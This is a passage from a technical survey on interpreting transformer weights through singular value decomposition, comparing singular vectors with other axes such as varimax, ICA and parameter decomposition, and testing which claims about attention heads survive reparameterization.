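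If the features spread evenly in all directions, C_X is a multiple of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Real features don't seem to be spread this evenly. Franco and colleagues approximated GPT-2 small's features with 24,576 vectors per layer from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned vectors. By their measure, the most crowded direction in a layer had roughly 11 to 56 times the average share. They also prove a bound for features that are nearly even, but if both sides are equally uneven, it is informative only when the excess over the average is below about 11%, and GPT-2 is far outside that range. In their toy model, the match remained fairly good at similar levels of unevenness, and undoing the whitening significantly improved it.

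The theorem is narrower than its informal statement suggests. The proof assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix that already has the whitened form, and shows that training recovers this matrix and no other. The whitening therefore comes from the choice of target. That choice is reasonable, since the whitened form is the least-squares solution to the problem of scoring 1 for the pair (x₁, y₁) and 0 for every other pair. The result also covers only one pair of features and a QK product without position-dependent rotation, and it does not cover OV products or MLP matrices.

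We don't know the true features of a language model, so we can't compute C_X directly. Under the theorem's assumptions, the covariance of the query tokens equals p(1 − p)C_X, so an analyst could multiply the singular vectors by the covariance of the stream instead. This would only be approximate for real text, where some features are much more common than others and many occur together. With several pairs of features, the whitened detectors are generally not perpendicular, so an ordinary SVD can't return them all. It might then also help to weight the matrix before decomposing it, as the compression methods do.

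### Lengths taken from the vocabulary

One can also derive an inner product from the model's outputs. A word's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final normalized stream vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and the stream vectors by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves every prediction unchanged. The output step alone therefore gives no reason to prefer ordinary lengths. This is consistent with the argument from normalization, because the change happens after the last normalization.

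Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to choose A in 2024. Their causal inner product, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as gender and language. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the practical version, which whitens the unembedding vectors by their covariance over the vocabulary. For a stream vector u, the corresponding length is

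√(uᵀ Cov u)

where Cov is that covariance. This is simply the standard deviation of the scores that u gives to all the words, so a write direction counts as long if it separates words strongly.

In the earlier five-word vocabulary of "summer", "warm", "the", "cold" and "winter", the unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. Under the vocabulary's inner product, they have lengths of 0.96 and 0.66 and are 61° apart, so an SVD using that inner product could not return both as write directions.

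There is some evidence that the choice matters. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the unembedding matrix found no coherent features without whitening. However, the evidence is examples of features, and the experiment covers only that matrix. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the original derivation applies only to the final layer. A write direction of a head in layer 3 may have most of its effect through later heads and MLPs, which the vocabulary's covariance doesn't describe.

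A single inner product may not be enough even at the output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two stream vectors by how much the predicted probabilities differ. For small changes, this again leads to a covariance of unembedding vectors, but with each word weighted by its current probability. The appropriate inner product therefore changes with context, whereas an SVD needs one that is fixed for all inputs.

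Park and colleagues also point out that the usual way of steering a model adds a probe, which detects a concept through a dot product, to a stream vector. These are different kinds of object, and adding them makes sense only if the geometry is Euclidean. In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe for third-person verbs to the final stream vector also shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to". Their alternative mostly shifted probability from verbs like "maintain" to forms like "maintains".

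A head's singular vectors are either write directions, which the head adds to the residual stream, or read directions, which it uses to detect what is in the stream. Multiplying a write direction by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on word scores. Multiplying a read direction by the same matrix treats a detector as if it were something in the stream, so word lists for read directions rely more heavily on the ordinary inner product. To check such a list, one can multiply the read direction by the covariance of the head's inputs and make the list again. If the theme changes, the first list may describe the detector rather than the inputs that typically activate it.

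## Singular vectors compared with other axes for the same space

A singular vector may not be a direction that the network uses, even if its singular value is well separated from the others, its sign is fixed and the inner product is sensible. For example, if a head detects plural words and past-tense words along two read directions 70° apart, an SVD cannot return both, because the read directions it returns are perpendicular. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether singular vectors match the directions a network uses, and the most direct ones use a small model whose features are visible.

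### A toy model with visible features

Franco and colleagues built a model in which every token is a sum of feature vectors. In the smaller version, the model learns 20 feature vectors in a 10-dimensional space. Each feature appears at random with a strength between 0 and 1, and the model has to recover those strengths from the token, which pushes it to keep the features apart. An attention head trains at the same time to match a target score. If feature i is in the query token and feature j is in the key token, the pair adds a chosen number T_ij, multiplied by both strengths, to that score.

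When only one pair had a target, the trained QK product had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the query feature, and the right one matched the key feature. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 pairs had targets ranging from 7 to 26. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the sizes of the targets.

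Several features can match singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, the features moved towards being perpendicular during training. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector settled at about step 1,500. The second had turned towards its feature by about step 4,000, and that feature then shifted abruptly towards being perpendicular to the first. Franco and colleagues suggest that training separates the features because overlap makes the strengths harder to recover.

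A real model has less room to give each head its own directions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads reading from a 768-dimensional residual stream. If each head needed six perpendicular directions that no other head used, the heads would need 864 dimensions in total.

The match held for 10 to 30 features, head dimensions from 4 to 10, five random seeds and a hundredfold range of attention-loss weights. It failed only when features were so rare that pairs of them almost never occurred. It also held in a version with rotary position encoding.

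### What equal targets would do

Every run with several pairs gives each pair a different target, so the singular values always have gaps between them. The robustness checks and the rotary run use targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15, and the runs with more pairs use targets that decline in equal steps.

Suppose instead that four pairs share the same target, and that the features on each side are orthonormal. The ideal QK product is

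Ω = t(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ + x₃y₃ᵀ + x₄y₄ᵀ)

All four singular values equal t, which leaves the singular vectors free to rotate, as with the evenly learned facts in the one-layer model trained with Muon. Training would leave a small error E, which breaks the tie but has no reason to break it in favour of the features. With two pairs, and with eᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀEyⱼ, the singular vectors turn away from the features by an angle θ, where

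tan 2θ = (e₁₂ + e₂₁) / (e₁₁ − e₂₂)

Making all the errors ten times smaller doesn't change this angle. If the pairs had different strengths, the denominator would also include their difference, and small errors would hardly matter. So a head with equal targets could attend correctly while an SVD returned mixtures of its features. Repeating the experiment with all four targets set to 20 would test this.

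In their test with unevenly spread features, Franco and colleagues recorded each feature's largest cosine with any singular vector, and the average stayed above 0.75. If the singular vectors were a random rotation of four orthonormal features, this average would be about 0.78, and for two features it would be 0.90. A score of 0.75 therefore can't show whether the singular vectors match the individual features or only span the same four-dimensional space. The robustness checks use a stricter score that compares each feature only with the singular vector of the same rank. A random rotation of four features would average about 0.42 on that score.

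### Attention scores in trained models

The evidence from real models is indirect because a language model's true features are unknown. If a head attends because of one pair of features, and that pair matches one pair of singular vectors, a single term of the QK product should supply most of the attention score. Franco and Crovella had already found that GPT-2 small's attention scores are sparse, with a few terms supplying most of the score.

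Franco and colleagues later tracked this sparsity through the training of Pythia-160M, a language model published with many intermediate checkpoints. They examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. In their prompt for this task, Simon and Andrew are at a restaurant and Simon gives a basketball to someone, so the model should continue with "Andrew".

Since only differences between a query's scores affect its attention, they decomposed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, which they call relative attention. If cₖ is the contribution of term k, their measure of sparsity is

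S = (mean of |cₖ|)² / (mean of cₖ²)

S equals 1 when all 64 contributions have the same size and 1/64 when only one is nonzero. S fell during training, so the contributions became sparser. This decrease disappeared when the singular vectors were randomly rotated.

They also counted how many terms were needed to reach the relative attention. In Pythia, the number was typically one to four. For GPT-2, they averaged over 128 prompts and describe the number as small in most cases.

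The count is weaker evidence than S, because negative contributions reduce the total that the largest terms have to reach. Suppose the 64 contributions were random draws from a standard normal distribution. Their sum would typically have a magnitude of about 8. The five largest would be about 2.3, 2.0, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, which add up to 9.1. If the sum were 5, the three largest would be enough. A head with no sparse structure could therefore get a count of three to five. This cancellation doesn't affect S, which also has a control, though its evidence from Pythia comes from only one prompt.

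The largest contributions often came from terms with the smallest singular values. This can happen because a term's contribution also depends on how strongly the tokens project onto its vectors. A few large singular values therefore do not fully explain the sparsity, and an analyst who examines only the largest ones may miss the terms that determine where the head attends.

The toy model gives a reason to name these small terms cautiously. When the head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the pairs with the lowest targets all shared the smallest singular vector. Such a vector represents several features, and the head can confuse the query feature of one pair with the key feature of another. Franco and colleagues also mention that some singular vectors in real models may follow directions shared by many features rather than any single feature.

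### Two kinds of random rotation

The random rotation in the Pythia experiment changes all the singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged. This produces a different matrix, which would give different attention scores. The control shows that the learned directions matter, but it can't show that each vector is right.

Suppose three features lie in the span of three singular vectors with nearly equal singular values, but each vector mixes all three. One feature pair's score would then be spread over three terms. If the three shares were equal, S would be 3/64, or about 0.05. After a random rotation of everything, S would be about 0.4 for a flat spectrum. A mixed cluster would therefore pass the test almost as easily as three perfectly aligned vectors.

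A stricter control would rotate only the vectors inside one cluster, applying the same random rotation to the left and right vectors. In GPT-2 small, neighbouring singular values of a QK product differ by about 1.1% on average, so ten consecutive values cover a range of about 10%. Rotating their vectors would change that part of the matrix by at most about 10% of its size. If one vector had accounted for the whole score, S would rise from 0.016 to about 0.06. If S barely changed, there would be no evidence that the original vectors were better than other axes for the same span.

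Franco and colleagues report no rotation within a cluster. Other studies of singular vectors have mostly used a different kind of control, comparing a chosen set of singular vectors with another set.

### Switching single directions off

Ahmad and colleagues gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask value between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the masks to keep its predictions close to the originals while using as few directions as possible. They trained separate masks for three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing between "he" and "she", and predicting a number greater than an earlier one.

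| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The masked model did well on pronouns but poorly on exact match in the greater-than task. In the OV and MLP matrices, "removed" directions (those with mask value 0) still operate, but on activations from an altered prompt with a different correct answer, so they keep contributing whatever the two prompts have in common. The masks therefore pick out directions that carry the difference between the prompts, and the other 91–97% may still be needed to write a sensible sentence.

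The overall percentages are also a poor guide to how many directions a single head needs. GPT-2 small has 144 × 64 = 9,216 QK directions, and 8.7% of them is about 800, which could be roughly six in every head or all 64 in a dozen heads. A more relevant finding is that most heads had high mask values along only a few directions. The learned selection also reproduced the model's predictions much better than the largest singular directions or a random selection did, which is further evidence against ranking directions by singular value.

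Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the masks can only select from fixed singular vectors. Training masks on randomly rotated axes for each head's 64-dimensional space could test whether the singular vectors are special. If a task needs a particular six-dimensional subspace, six singular vectors can cover it if they lie within it, whereas a random basis would generally need all 64 vectors. But this comparison would identify only the subspace. If six terms have mask value 1 and the rest have 0, the masked matrix is the sum of those six terms, and any other way of writing that sum gives the same predictions.

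In the pronoun experiments, replacing the values along gender-related directions reversed nearly all predictions only when the singular values were also made much larger, by up to 20 times in one test. Those directions can control the answer, but an edit this strong doesn't measure how much the unedited model depends on them.

### Labelling and editing the heads of CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* tests singular vectors in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The study can therefore compare a head's write directions with phrases as well as single tokens. It covers the last four layers, with 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head, or 4,096 directions in total. It searches more than 1.3 million phrases and describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few related ones. One direction was described as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren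 trees in winter", and another as shades of red.

The researchers then used these labels to edit the model for Waterbirds, a test set in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. They used GPT-5-mini to pick out the directions whose labels related to backgrounds or locations, and set those directions' singular values to zero.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
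|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by another method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the labels contain real information, because nobody used the bird images to choose the directions. However, removing whole heads gives most of the same gain. Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening task-relevant directions and weakening the others raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three image datasets. Suppressing unsafe content raised the share of safe results retrieved for unsafe queries from 29.3% to 29.5% in one retrieval direction and from 38.9% to 40.4% in the other.

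Because the phrase weights can't be negative, each label describes only one end of a direction. If only one end is about backgrounds and the sign is effectively random, the procedure would miss that direction about half the time.

Like the masks, the Waterbirds edit depends only on the sum of the removed terms. It would have worked equally well if the SVD had mixed several background features, as long as the labels still mentioned backgrounds. One could test the individual axes by randomly rotating each head's 64 write directions, labeling the rotated directions in the same way, and comparing how coherent the two sets of labels are.

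### Detectors and effectors in MLP layers

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* estimates how much each detector-effector pair in GPT-2's MLP layers contributes directly to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that this takes orders of magnitude less computation than training a separate network to explain the model, and that it stays faithful to the original weights. Neither of these practical advantages is a reason to prefer singular vectors to other axes, because any exact decomposition adds up to the original weights and rotating a few vectors takes almost no computation.

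In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) compare the singular vectors of a whole weight matrix with those of blocks of its columns. They decompose each block and keep its top two terms. They measure the share of the matrix's actual squared output that lies along a typical write direction and subtract the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average difference was 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix. For the attention output matrix in layer 18, it was 0.383 for the blocks and 0.102 for the whole matrix.

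This comparison is biased towards the blocks. The singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1. With the default block width, the method keeps 36 directions for the MLP matrix and eight for the attention matrix, so the average share of the singular vectors is at most about 0.028 and 0.125 respectively. If those defaults apply, the eight singular vectors of the attention matrix together captured about 80% of the output. Different blocks, however, can return nearly the same write direction, which the average then counts repeatedly. A fairer test would measure how much of the output each set of directions captures jointly.

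### Rotating towards sparse columns

When the gaps between singular values don't determine the axes inside a cluster, another rule can. Psychologists faced this problem when they used factor analysis to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, because any rotation of the factors fitted the scores equally well. In 1958 Henry Kaiser proposed varimax, a method for finding the rotation that gives each column of the loading matrix a few large entries and many small ones.

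Let X be a matrix with n rows and k columns, R a k × k orthogonal matrix, and Y = XR. Varimax chooses R to maximize

Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢⱼ²)² ]

Each bracket is the variance of the squared entries in one column. If one write direction is for cities and another is for instruments, "Paris" might have scores (3, 0) and "violin" (0, 3). The squared entries in each column are then 9 and 0, so each column has a variance of 20.25 and the total is 40.5. After a 45° rotation, every squared entry is 4.5 and the total is zero. Varimax would recover the separate lists for cities and instruments, though their signs and order would remain arbitrary.

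The rows of X need a meaning that does not depend on the basis chosen for the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream leaves the network's function unchanged, as the previous section explained, but it changes which vectors look sparse in stream coordinates. It would therefore make little sense to apply varimax to raw write directions. Better choices for X are scores for vocabulary items, entries for MLP neurons, or the projections of many tokens onto a head's read directions.

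Sparse columns are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily correct. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2023) shows that varimax recovers the factors that produced the data if the factors are independent and each is leptokurtic, meaning that it has heavier tails than a bell curve.

A short calculation shows why. Let the factors z₁, …, zₖ be independent with mean zero and variance one, and let κₘ be the average of zₘ⁴, called the kurtosis. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a column of Y is the combination r·z, where r has length one, the average of its fourth power is

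3 + Σₘ rₘ⁴(κₘ − 3)

The mean square of each column is always 1, so only the fourth powers matter. If every κₘ is above 3, the sum of the fourth powers over all columns is largest when each column contains exactly one factor. If every κₘ equals 3, all rotations score the same, so varimax can't distinguish between them. If every κₘ is below 3, the true factors give the lowest score.

Rare features satisfy this condition. A feature present in 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 98, while one present in half the tokens has a kurtosis of 1. The dividing line is at about 21%, so varimax suits specific topics better than broad grammatical properties. Independence is harder to satisfy, since words about hotels and words about cities tend to occur together.

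Thamm and colleagues found that the entries of most singular vectors in an image classifier follow a bell curve. Sparse factors could still be present, because a mixture of many sparse factors also looks like a bell curve. Varimax can search for such factors, but it returns a rotation even for pure noise. An analyst should therefore check that different samples of rows lead to the same axes, and that the varimax score is higher than for random data of the same size.

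### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where it is often used to separate voices recorded by several microphones. It looks for directions along which the data are as independent as possible. Many versions maximize how far the kurtosis is from 3, whether above or below, so they can recover factors with light tails as well as heavy ones. ICA requires that at most one factor be Gaussian.

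ICA on a head would use the projections of many tokens onto the read space. It normally rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for a rotation. The resulting read vectors depend on the sample of text and usually aren't perpendicular in the ordinary sense, as in the compression methods that weight lengths by the data. ICA can therefore separate two features whose read directions are 70° apart.

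### The price of rotating across unequal singular values

Rotating the read and write directions of M = UΣVᵀ by orthogonal matrices Q and P gives U′ = UP and V′ = VQ, and

M = U′(PᵀΣQ)V′ᵀ

The matrix in the middle is usually no longer diagonal. For singular values of 5 and 3, rotating both sides by 45° gives a middle matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 4), for suitable signs. An input along the first new read direction now produces 4 units along the first write direction and 1 along the second. The read and write directions are no longer paired one to one, so describing the head as a list of separate detectors, each with its own output, leaves out the off-diagonal terms.

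If both sides turn by the same angle θ, the off-diagonal entries have size

½(σ₁ − σ₂) |sin 2θ|

For singular values of 3.02 and 3.00, rotating both sides by the same angle creates off-diagonal entries of at most 0.01, so a common rotation inside a cluster leaves the matrix almost diagonal. Rotating the two sides separately can create large off-diagonal entries even when the values are equal. If both values are 3, rotating only the read side by 30° reduces the diagonal entries to about 2.6 and creates off-diagonal entries of magnitude 1.5. To keep the pairing, one can choose a single rotation that makes both sides reasonably sparse, even if each side alone would be sparser under a different rotation.

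Rohe and Zeng accept the loss of pairing. Their model has a full middle matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each factor on one side is linked to each factor on the other. For a head with 64 dimensions, this replaces 64 singular values with up to 4,096 numbers. The matrix is still readable if most of these numbers are close to zero.

Sometimes those extra links describe the head better than a diagonal matrix. Suppose a query feature x₁ should attend equally to two different key features, y₁ and y₂, where all three are unit vectors and y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular. The QK product is 3x₁(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ. It has one nonzero singular value, 3√2, and its right singular vector is (y₁ + y₂)/√2. This vector blends two features even though there is no narrow gap between singular values and no other term that could mix with this one. This case doesn't arise in the toy model of Franco and colleagues,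 where each relevant feature has exactly one partner. It also can't be identified from the product alone, because a head that detects a single feature along y₁ + y₂ would have the same weights.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition uses the model's behaviour to split its weights. Researchers introduced an attribution-based version and a more scalable stochastic version in 2025. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, like an SVD, but the terms don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix.

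An SVD can't return a separate singular vector for every feature when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Take three unit vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ in a plane, 120° apart. The sum a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ equals 1.5 times the identity matrix. Its two singular values are equal, so the SVD returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular vectors instead of the original three. Any other three unit vectors 120° apart in the plane give the same matrix, so no method can identify the original three from the weights alone.

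The extra information comes from removing terms. For each input, the method estimates which terms the model needs, fully or partly removes the others in various combinations, and trains the terms so that the model's output stays nearly the same. The terms must also add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible.

The stochastic version chooses the combinations at random, while the new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the ones that do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary terms each change a score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically changes the score by about 0.16. Removing only the upward ones changes it by 5, but random tests would rarely reveal a change that large.

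Bushnaq and colleagues found that the terms in attention layers typically span several heads, and a separate SVD of each head can't find such structure. One query term responded to some forms of verbs such as "is" and interacted with two different key terms, a one-to-many link that a diagonal middle matrix leaves out. Together with one of these key terms, it detected "it" followed by such a verb.

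The method's decomposition also carries over between equivalent factorizations. If W_V is a sum of terms pₖqₖᵀ, then SW_V is the sum of (Spₖ)qₖᵀ. The read vectors qₖ are unchanged, and with W_OS⁻¹ as the output matrix, removing any term has the same effect as before. A set of terms that passes the removal tests for W_V therefore also passes for every equivalent pair. The singular vectors of W_V don't carry over this way, because S doesn't keep them perpendicular. Each term keeps its sign ambiguity, and penalties on the size of the weights could still lead training to different terms.

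Unlike the SVD, however, VPD requires training on data, and its terms can depend on the text, the settings and the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly compare it with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's layers. VPD's terms were about as easy to interpret and less prone to splitting one feature into several narrower ones. A comparison with singular vectors on the same small model would measure the benefit of the additional training.

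Another approach learns whole subspaces instead of single axes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a model's activation space into subspaces without using labels. Interventions in GPT-2 small tested how well these subspaces matched the variables in known circuits. In models with about two billion parameters, the method found separate subspaces for knowledge from the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. Rotations within a subspace do no harm because it has no preferred axes. But the method still has to divide the space correctly, since a feature split across two subspaces causes the same problem as one split across two singular vectors.

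## Which claims about a head survive

There is a direct way to find out whether a conclusion about a head depends on an arbitrary choice. An analyst can change the arbitrary part at random, repeat the analysis, and see whether the conclusion changes. For an attention head, the changes to try are:

- flip the signs of randomly chosen pairs of singular vectors
- rotate the vectors of each cluster by a random orthogonal matrix, using the same matrix for the read and write sides
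- replace (W_O, W_V) by (W_O S⁻¹, S W_V) for a random invertible S, and change the query and key matrices in the same way as far as the architecture allows
- fold in the normalization gains, then rotate the whole residual stream

Only the rotation inside a cluster changes the matrix at all, and then by no more than the width of the cluster.

Kim runs checks like this on gradient-based measurements, after first confirming that the rewritten network still gives the same outputs. Otherwise, a changed conclusion could mean that the network has changed. No classifier in these audits changed its predictions, although rounding altered 0.0492% of next-token predictions in one audit of GPT-2 large. Rounding errors stay small when S doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. A matrix of random Gaussian entries can easily stretch one direction a hundred times more than another. A random rotation,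 followed by rescaling each coordinate by a factor between ¼ and 4, stretches directions unevenly enough to expose most problems.

As with the earlier stability test, passing doesn't make a claim true, because an untrained random matrix passes too.

### Common claims

The table applies the test to claims that an analysis of weights might make.

| Claim | Freedom that threatens it | Verdict | Safer wording |
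|---|---|---|---|
| The OV product has rank 40 | None, but rounding blurs it | Survives | With gains folded in, 40 singular values exceed 1% of the largest |
| The OV singular values fall steeply | Rescaling of stream coordinates | Survives if the normalization is stated | With gains folded in, the first is ten times the tenth |
| The head reads mainly from a five-dimensional space | Rotation | Survives if there is a clear gap after the fifth value | Give the gap and the largest principal angle under a stated perturbation |
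| Term 3 reads months and writes seasons | Sign and rotation | Survives for an isolated term with both ends shown | One end of v₃ reads months and writes seasons; list what the other end reads and writes |
| Term 3 means "summer" | Sign | Fails | List both ends |
| Term 12 matters more than term 13 | Rotation | Fails inside a cluster | Terms 10 to 14 have similar singular values and share this span |
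| Value coordinate 17 encodes tense | Factorization | Fails | The head reads tense along this stream direction |
| W_V has a large norm or a flat spectrum, so the head is strong or broad | Factorization | Fails | Give the norm or spectrum of the OV product |
| The head copies, because its eigenvalues are positive | None | Survives | The head copies on average |
| The first head feeds the second head's keys | Rescaling of stream coordinates | Survives for folded products | Give the score and its random baseline |
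| Head 5 has the largest gradient, so it matters most | Factorization | Fails | Removing head 5 raises the loss most |
| Fine-tuning added a new direction | Sign, rotation and sometimes factorization | Depends on the gaps | Give the new vector's overlap with old vectors of similar singular value |

The claim about value coordinate 17 does not survive, because after a random rotation of the 64 value coordinates, the new coordinate 17 typically has a cosine of only about 0.125 with the old one. An architecture that gates each value coordinate is an exception, because the gates restrict S.

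The problem with W_V also affects a common way of displaying attention. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the attended token's value vector to show how large a vector the head moves from each position. But S can change that length. In the earlier head that reads plural and past tense, the value vectors for "cats" and "walked" have lengths 2 and 1 with the original weights, and 2 and about 1.41 after the change by S. The vectors that reach the stream have lengths 2 and 1 in both cases, so measuring the length after multiplying by W_O is safer.

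### Eigenvalues and copying heads

A head copies if attending to a token raises the score of that same token. To detect this, Elhage and colleagues use the matrix

C = W_U W_O W_V W_E

where W_E turns each vocabulary item into a stream vector and W_U is the unembedding. The entry in row a and column b is the amount by which attending to token b raises the score of token a, apart from normalization. An eigenvector z of C satisfies Cz = λz. If λ is positive, a weighted set of tokens raises the scores of that same set. Such an eigenvector usually has entries of both signs, so it describes two groups, for example singular and plural words, each of which raises its own scores and lowers the other's.

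A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a trained model with one attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads as significantly copying because those heads had sufficiently positive eigenvalues, and this was consistent with inspection of the matrices.

This test gives the same result under every change on the list. The nonzero eigenvalues of C equal those of the small matrix M = W_V W_E W_U W_O, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Inserting S turns M into SMS⁻¹. If Mz = λz, then SMS⁻¹(Sz) = λSz, so the eigenvalue is the same.

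The same argument applies to any invertible change T of the residual stream, which turns an OV product M into TMT⁻¹. For an eigenvector, the output is the eigenvalue times the input, and this remains true in any coordinates. A singular value is a ratio of the output's length to the input's length, and only rotations preserve lengths. (Multiplying the whole stream by one number also leaves the singular values of TMT⁻¹ unchanged.) For example, if M again has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and the first stream coordinate is doubled in both the input and the output, the new matrix has rows (3, 0) and (2, 5), with the same eigenvalues but different singular values.

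| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Singular values | 6.71 and 2.24 | 5.54 and 2.71 |

At the level of tokens, C stays the same because W_E becomes TW_E and W_U becomes W_U T⁻¹. Its singular values therefore stay the same too.

A change of stream coordinates T can change the eigenvalues of a QK product. The product takes two stream vectors and returns a number, so T turns Ω = W_QᵀW_K into (T⁻¹)ᵀΩT⁻¹. For example, doubling all the stream coordinates divides the eigenvalues by four. Bento suggests describing each head by a set of invariants that includes the QK eigenvalues and the OV singular values. Both stay the same under rotations of the stream, but not under other coordinate changes.

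Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe these matrices as copying on average, since the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. The diagonal of C shows which tokens are exceptions.

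An invariant quantity can also be unstable. The eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 1000) and (0, 1) are both 1. Changing the zero to 0.001 moves them to 0 and 2, but moves the singular values by at most 0.001. An analyst who has only quantized weights should therefore repeat the eigenvalue test with added noise.

### Composition scores between heads

A later head can read what an earlier head has written, either to decide where to attend or to pass the information on. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and measure it from the weights. If M₁ is the earlier head's OV product, and Ω₂ and M₂ are the later head's QK and OV products, the three scores are

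- queries: ‖Ω₂ᵀM₁‖ / (‖Ω₂‖ ‖M₁‖)
- keys: ‖Ω₂M₁‖ / (‖Ω₂‖ ‖M₁‖)
- values: ‖M₂M₁‖ / (‖M₂‖ ‖M₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of squared entries. Writing both matrices in the last score as SVDs shows what it measures. If the later head has singular values σᵢ and read directions vᵢ, and the earlier head has singular values τⱼ and write directions pⱼ, then

‖M₂M₁‖² = Σᵢⱼ σᵢ²τⱼ²(vᵢ·pⱼ)²

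The score is large when the strong write directions of the first head line up with the strong read directions of the second. For unrelated directions, (vᵢ·pⱼ)² averages 1/d, so the score is about 1/√d, or 0.036 in a stream of 768 dimensions. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices.

The scores depend only on whole products, so they aren't affected by sign flips, exact rotations of tied vectors, changes by S or rotations of the stream. Rescaling individual stream coordinates does affect them, so the gains have to be folded in first.

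Scores computed from separate factors fail the test. Suppose the earlier head's W_O has perpendicular unit columns o₁ and o₂, and the later head's W_K reads only along o₁. Then ‖W_K W_O‖/(‖W_K‖ ‖W_O‖) is 0.71. Multiplying the first value coordinate by 10 and dividing the first column of W_O by 10 leaves the head's function unchanged but lowers the score to 0.10. Rescaling the second coordinate and column in the same way instead raises the score to 0.995.

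The test would also have caught a real bug. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that their software had moved a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other before computing the norm. That is allowed for eigenvalues but not for norms. For composition through keys, one of the versions it computed was

‖W_K M₁ W_Qᵀ‖ instead of ‖W_QᵀW_K M₁‖

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head. An equivalent query-key pair turns the matrix inside the first norm into S(W_K M₁ W_Qᵀ)S⁻¹, whose norm generally changes with S. The intended score stays the same. The corrected diagram kept the main result, that the induction heads in a two-layer model read keys from a head that attends to the previous token. It also showed that two of these heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

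### Rankings based on gradients

Researchers often rank heads by the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, and prune the heads at the bottom. Earlier, a rescaling of DistilBERT's query and key matrices completely reversed such a ranking. The reason is simple. If W_Q is multiplied by c and W_K divided by c, the gradient for W_Q shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient for W_K grows by c. With original gradient lengths g_Q and g_K, the squared score of the head becomes

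g_Q²/c² + c²g_K²

If both gradients are nonzero, a very large or very small c can make this quantity arbitrarily large. Kim proves that, because each head in plain attention has its own c, any ranking of the heads occurs in some equivalent network.

Kim measured the effect in 66 audits, each covering one layer of a text classifier. In the median audit, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after the change. Private training methods clip, or shorten, a training example's gradient if its length exceeds a limit. The change altered whether the gradient was clipped for 20.8% of examples in the median audit, and for at most 50% in any audit.

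Kim pruned the 22 lowest-ranked heads in each of two equivalent versions of an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The two selections differed in four heads. After pruning, the version with the original trained weights had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, while the other had 94.84%.

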